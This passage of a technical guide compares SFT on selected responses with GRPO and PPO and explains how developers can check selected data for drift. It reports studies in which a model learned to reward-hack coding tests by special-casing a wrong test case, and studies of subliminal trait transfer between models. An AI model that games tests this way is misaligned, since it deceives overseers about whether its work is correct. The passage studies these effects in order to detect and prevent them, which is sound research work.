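GRPO lowers the probability of the two wrong answers directly, while SFT gives them zero weight.

SFT learns from failures in the sense that its first step is, on average, the same with or without a baseline. Making one response more probable must make others less probable, so the directions ∇log π_θ(y), weighted by the model's probability of each response, sum to zero over all possible responses. Subtracting a constant from every response's training weight therefore leaves the average step unchanged. If the pipeline keeps every correct response, the first SFT step points, on average, in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest.

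The baseline changes the noise, and the average squared weight is a rough measure of that noise. If the pass rate is p, this measure is p for SFT on correct responses and p(1 − p) with the pass rate as the baseline. At a pass rate of 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.09, so the baseline removes nine tenths of the noise. At 0.1, they are 0.1 and 0.09, so it removes only a tenth. When every response passes, the average SFT step is zero and the actual step is pure noise. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* leaves out groups with identical rewards from its reinforcement learning for this reason, and a developer running SFT can do the same by dropping prompts that the model always solves.

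The methods also weight prompts differently. The next table shows how strongly the average first step pushes up a prompt's pass rate, relative to SFT on every correct response.

| Method | Pass rate 0.9 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on every correct response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT on at most one correct response, N = 8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| GRPO with large groups | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

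Keeping every correct response fills the dataset with easy prompts, but at the first training step the effect of most of that extra data cancels out. Keeping at most one correct response per prompt does give hard prompts extra weight. GRPO emphasises both very easy and very hard prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, and a small standard deviation makes the step larger. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which removes this effect and makes different kinds of task more comparable.

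SFT and reinforcement learning diverge after the first step. SFT continues to train on samples from the old model and moves towards a fixed target, the selection policy. Reinforcement learning draws new samples from the updated model and can continue until the reward stops rising. *Llama 2* describes this as breadth against depth, since rejection sampling draws K responses per prompt from one fixed model, while PPO generates one response at a time from a changing model. More frequent rounds of selection reduce the difference. In the limit of one gradient step per round, with a verifier and every correct response kept, the loop is REINFORCE without a baseline.

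### Experiments that compare the two

Sessa and colleagues compared the two kinds of update with the same target. They trained a T5 model to summarise news articles, with a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. They aimed for the best-of-8 policy in three ways: SFT on best-of-8 samples, a policy gradient that minimises the divergence in the other direction, and an equally weighted mixture of the two. The policy gradient and the mixture raised the summaries' reward ranks by similar amounts, and SFT alone did worse. Only the mixture did well on both divergences from the best-of-8 policy. All three methods had the same ideal solution, so the gap comes from how they learn.

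More recent evidence also favours reinforcement learning, but is harder to interpret. In the 2026 comparison by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning beat SFT for seven of eight models, but a stronger teacher wrote the SFT responses, so the methods differed in their source of data as well as their kind of update. Lambert reviews studies that compare policy gradients with DPO, finds that DPO does slightly worse, and adds that the data often matters far more than the algorithm. Because DPO also learns from rejected responses, its slightly worse results suggest that using those responses doesn't fully explain the advantage of reinforcement learning, and that fresh samples may contribute.

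The main argument for the selection loop over PPO is stability. When Lin and colleagues ran PPO, the model would sometimes suddenly refuse to answer or produce incomplete sentences, and training then collapsed. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient as far as 0.05 raised the final reward, but below that the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, a pattern they saw over more than 20 runs. They therefore trained with three random seeds, kept the best models, and restarted collapsed runs from a checkpoint three iterations earlier. With the selection loop, they mainly had to tune the learning rate.

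## Checking what the selected data taught the model

After SFT on selected responses, the model usually scores differently on the developer's tests. Selection causes only part of that change, because training on any batch of similar text would cause some of it. The model may also have changed in ways the tests don't measure.

### A control trained on random responses

The first check is to train a second model on responses picked at random from the same candidates, with the same prompts, number of responses per prompt and training settings. Lambert used this kind of control on GSM8K questions, comparing the best response per prompt with a random one. If the developer saved all N candidates, the control needs one more training run but no new generation or scoring.

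The total gain then splits into two parts:

selected − start = (random − start) + (selected − random)

If accuracy rises from 40% to 46% and the control reaches 45%, selection accounts for one of the six percentage points gained, but a developer who hadn't run the control would attribute all six to selection.

In theory the control should barely change, because SFT on a model's own unselected samples leaves the model unchanged on average. In practice the control can improve, for example if the developer sampled at a low temperature or used a helpful system prompt that is absent from the training data. It can also get much worse, as the unfiltered model in *daVinci-Agency* did, and then the selected model can beat it without improving on the starting model. The developer therefore needs to evaluate the starting model too.

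Two training sets with the same number of responses can contain different amounts of text. If the accepted responses are a third longer than average, the selected model trains on a third more tokens. To correct for this, a second control can use, for each prompt, a random candidate about as long as the accepted one. If that control does as well as the selected model, the gain came from length. If a verifier selects the responses, a control that picks at random among those that pass separates the effect of the tie rule from that of the verifier.

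### Comparing accepted and rejected responses

The developer next checks for features that the scorer was not meant to reward, such as length, refusals, flattery, hedging or heavy use of lists. For each feature, the developer divides the share of accepted responses that have it by the share of all candidates that have it. A ratio of 1 means that selection did not change how common the feature is. If 5% of candidates flatter the user, best-of-8 can raise that share to at most 34%, because at most 34% of sets of eight contain a flattering candidate.

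The comparison should be made within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. Otherwise, a rule that gives hard questions more weight would seem to favour long answers only because hard questions have longer answers.

Accepted answers may be longer because correct answers include their working, so a high ratio isn't always a fault. Comparing the lengths of accepted correct answers and rejected correct answers to the same question shows whether the scorer gives longer answers higher scores even when correctness is equal.

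Features such as flattery need a classifier, and its mistakes push the ratio towards 1. Suppose flattery appears in 5% of candidates and 10% of accepted responses, and the classifier flags 5% of innocent responses and misses 10% of flattering ones. It will report 9.25% and 13.5%, a ratio of 1.46 where the true one is 2. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, correct for this by measuring both error rates on responses that people have labelled:

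true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

This recovers the 5% and 10%.

The developer then measures the same features in the trained model's responses to new prompts. If SFT worked perfectly, these responses would show each feature about as often as the accepted responses do. A much lower rate suggests that the model learned little from the selection. A higher rate suggests another cause, such as a low sampling temperature. Some of the new prompts should be unrelated to the training task.

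### Drift caused by selection

Zeng and colleagues measured how much the choice of SFT data changes behaviour when nothing else differs. They define alignment drift as

Δ(selector) = b(model trained on selected data) − b(model trained on random data),

where b is a list of eight measurements: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, length, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), resistance to jailbreaks, and calibration. Both models train on the same number of tokens.

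The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets drawn from about 300,000 existing prompt-response pairs. One selector chose examples on which the current model had a high loss, another chose those with the highest quality scores, and a third chose examples to cover a wide range of topics. The table gives results for subsets containing 10% of the tokens, with three seeds per selector.

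| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diverse | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |
| Alignment-aware | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 25.2% |

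The loss and quality selectors score within a point of each other on the task, but they differ by eight points on refusing harmful requests. A developer who looked only at the task score would conclude that the two datasets were nearly equivalent.

The selected data explains some of the models' behavior. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality selector's data as in the pool, and the model trained on that data wrote the longest responses. The loss selector picked the most examples that agreed with the user's premise, at 1.31 times their share of the pool, and its model made the most sycophancy errors. But it also picked refusals at 1.25 times their share, and its model refused fewer harmful requests. The paper's claim that the data predicts the direction of drift is too strong, because counting refusals doesn't show which requests the model will learn to refuse.

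The alignment-aware selector starts from a quality or loss score and subtracts a penalty when the selected set's mix of features moves away from the pool's. It kept nearly all of the task gain and removed most of the drift.

These selectors choose among prompts as well as responses, whereas best-of-N keeps every prompt, so the amounts of drift may differ under best-of-N. In one of the paper's ablations, balancing the topics reduced the quality selector's drift in length only from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing style as well reduced it to 4.4. Most of the extra length therefore came from the kind of response selected, which best-of-N can change just as easily.

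The statistics are weaker than they look. Zeng and colleagues count a behaviour as changed if a 95% bootstrap interval over the three seeds excludes zero. With three paired differences, the usual bootstrap interval excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time even if nothing really changed. They also combine the eight changes into one drift score, supposedly in units of seed-to-seed variation. The largest score at this budget is 0.42, which would be smaller than the variation between seeds, so the separate measurements are a safer guide. The results table leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show changes that all five datasets caused.

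### Why correct labels are not enough

A label describes one property of a response, but SFT raises the probability of every token in it. Even when a verifier correctly confirms that a program works, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, including any plan to cheat that the model considered and dropped.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini. Each coding problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. They counted any such special-casing as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

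1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers used best-of-10 to select solutions without hacks and discarded any hacks that remained. They also searched the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge model had missed, which left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

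The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type, although none of its training examples contained a hack. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, the same responses made the model hack less. They plot the hack rates but don't give the numbers.

The reasoning in the accepted responses may explain this. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. The model was therefore trained on reasoning preoccupied with tests, paired with prompts that didn't call for it.

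A model that fit the data perfectly would never hack, so the effect depends on the model learning to reason about gaming the tests faster than it learns to finish honestly. Suppose a model thinks about gaming the tests in 10% of its responses, and hacks in 30% of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall hack rate of 4.8%. If training raises the share of responses with such thinking to 50% but only halves the hack rate in each group, the overall rate rises to 8%.

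The effect also depends on how often the model hacked before training. Training on the same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that the hack-free data produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. A commenter pointed out that this comparison overstates the effect of the hack-free data, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks and so taught the model to hack on request. The main result covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They also don't think this mechanism is why frontier models hack today.

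A difference between the prompt used for generation and the one used for training is a warning sign for developers. Removing a system prompt before training is common, and it is the purpose of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The model then learns whatever the prompt encouraged, except for what the filter removes.

### Subliminal learning

In the hacking experiment, a careful reader could have found the suspicious reasoning in the data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, is harder to detect because a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait.

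*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A system prompt told the "teacher" copy that it loved a particular animal, and the teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discarded outputs that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a "student" copy of the same model, without that system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, then asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

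With wolves as the trait, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, the best result for that set-up. The share was only 12.9% when the researchers asked the questions with an empty system prompt instead of Qwen's default. The result also depended on the rank used in LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. The rank sets the size of these matrices, and the share was 50.4% at rank 32, compared with 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and a preference for dolphins never transferred.

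Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from numbers the teacher wrote. The teacher's system prompt shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn a similar shift, which also makes it favour the animal. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. For four of the 16 animals, adding the shift directly did not induce the preference, and none of those four preferences transferred to the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly treats the effect as a drift that builds up during SFT, and uses the same direction to limit the drift during training.

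Nief's and Blank's groups both concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA. Blank's group added that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's updates separately. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found counterexamples to both claims in a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. Their control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

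| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |

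Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually slight. In Pythia, the strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small models without instruction tuning, so their results don't show how easily a more complex or harmful trait would spread.

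Best-of-N pipelines often meet the main condition, because the model that generates the candidates is usually the one trained on them. This is harmless if the generating model and the trained model are identical and use the same prompt, since the candidates then have no trait that the trained model lacks. The risk arises when the candidates come from a closely related model that behaves differently, such as the same model under a system prompt, or a checkpoint after reinforcement learning whose samples train an earlier checkpoint. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describe pipelines of the second kind. None of these experiments tested such a pipeline, so the size of the risk is unknown.

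A judge model used as the scorer could conceivably also pass on an odd preference through the responses it selects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists a similar variant of subliminal learning in which the teacher writes nothing. A method called logit-linear selection instead picks existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher prompted to have a given trait.

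The random control can't reveal a trait that came from the generator, because its training data came from the same generator. In the hacking experiment, a control trained on unfiltered candidates would probably have hacked even more than the filtered model, so the filter would have looked successful. Comparing the filtered model with the starting model reveals the problem. Another control, trained on samples that the starting model generates under its normal prompt, shows whether the generator or the extra training caused it.

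### Reading the results of one run

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 mathematics questions, using a system prompt that asks for patient, encouraging explanations. The developer uses a reward model to select one answer per question, then removes the system prompt before SFT. The figures below are invented, and the win rates are against the starting model.

| Measure | All candidates | Accepted | Starting model | Random control | Selected model |
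|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56% | 67% | 52% | 55% | 56% |
| Praise for a mistaken step | 20% | 21% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Average tokens | 240 | 320 | 210 | 238 | 310 |
| Win rate, reward model | – | – | 50% | 54% | 78% |
| Win rate, human raters | – | – | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| Correct on a coding test | – | – | 61% | 55% | 55% |

**Correct answers.** Accuracy rose by four points, but it also rose by three points in the random control, probably because the system prompt had improved the candidates. The remaining point is within the sampling error of about 1.1 points for 4,000 test questions. The accepted answers were correct 67% of the time, so the reward model could select better answers, but SFT didn't teach the model to produce them. Raising N would improve the accepted answers without fixing that. The developer should try more prompts, or keep using best-of-N when the model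 answers users.

Praise for mistakes is almost equally common in the candidates and the accepted answers, so selection hardly affected it. The control model trained on randomly chosen candidates also learned to praise mistakes, so the likely source is the system prompt used to generate the candidates. The developer should generate new candidates under a neutral prompt.

The random control's answers stayed close to the candidates' average length, so selection made the answers longer. If accepted correct answers are also much longer than rejected correct answers to the same questions, the reward model favours longer answers. The developer can then repeat the selection on the saved candidates, choosing the highest-scoring answer among those of similar length.

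Selection raised the win rate by 24 points when the reward model judged the responses and by one point when people did. The preference for length may explain part of the gap. The developer should also use human ratings to check whether a smaller N would do better.

Both trained models lost six points on coding, so the training caused the loss and changing the selection rule won't help. The usual remedies for forgetting, such as making fewer passes over the data, might help.

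The developer should change the system prompt first, because changing it requires new candidates, and any earlier checks of length and N would have to be repeated for those candidates.
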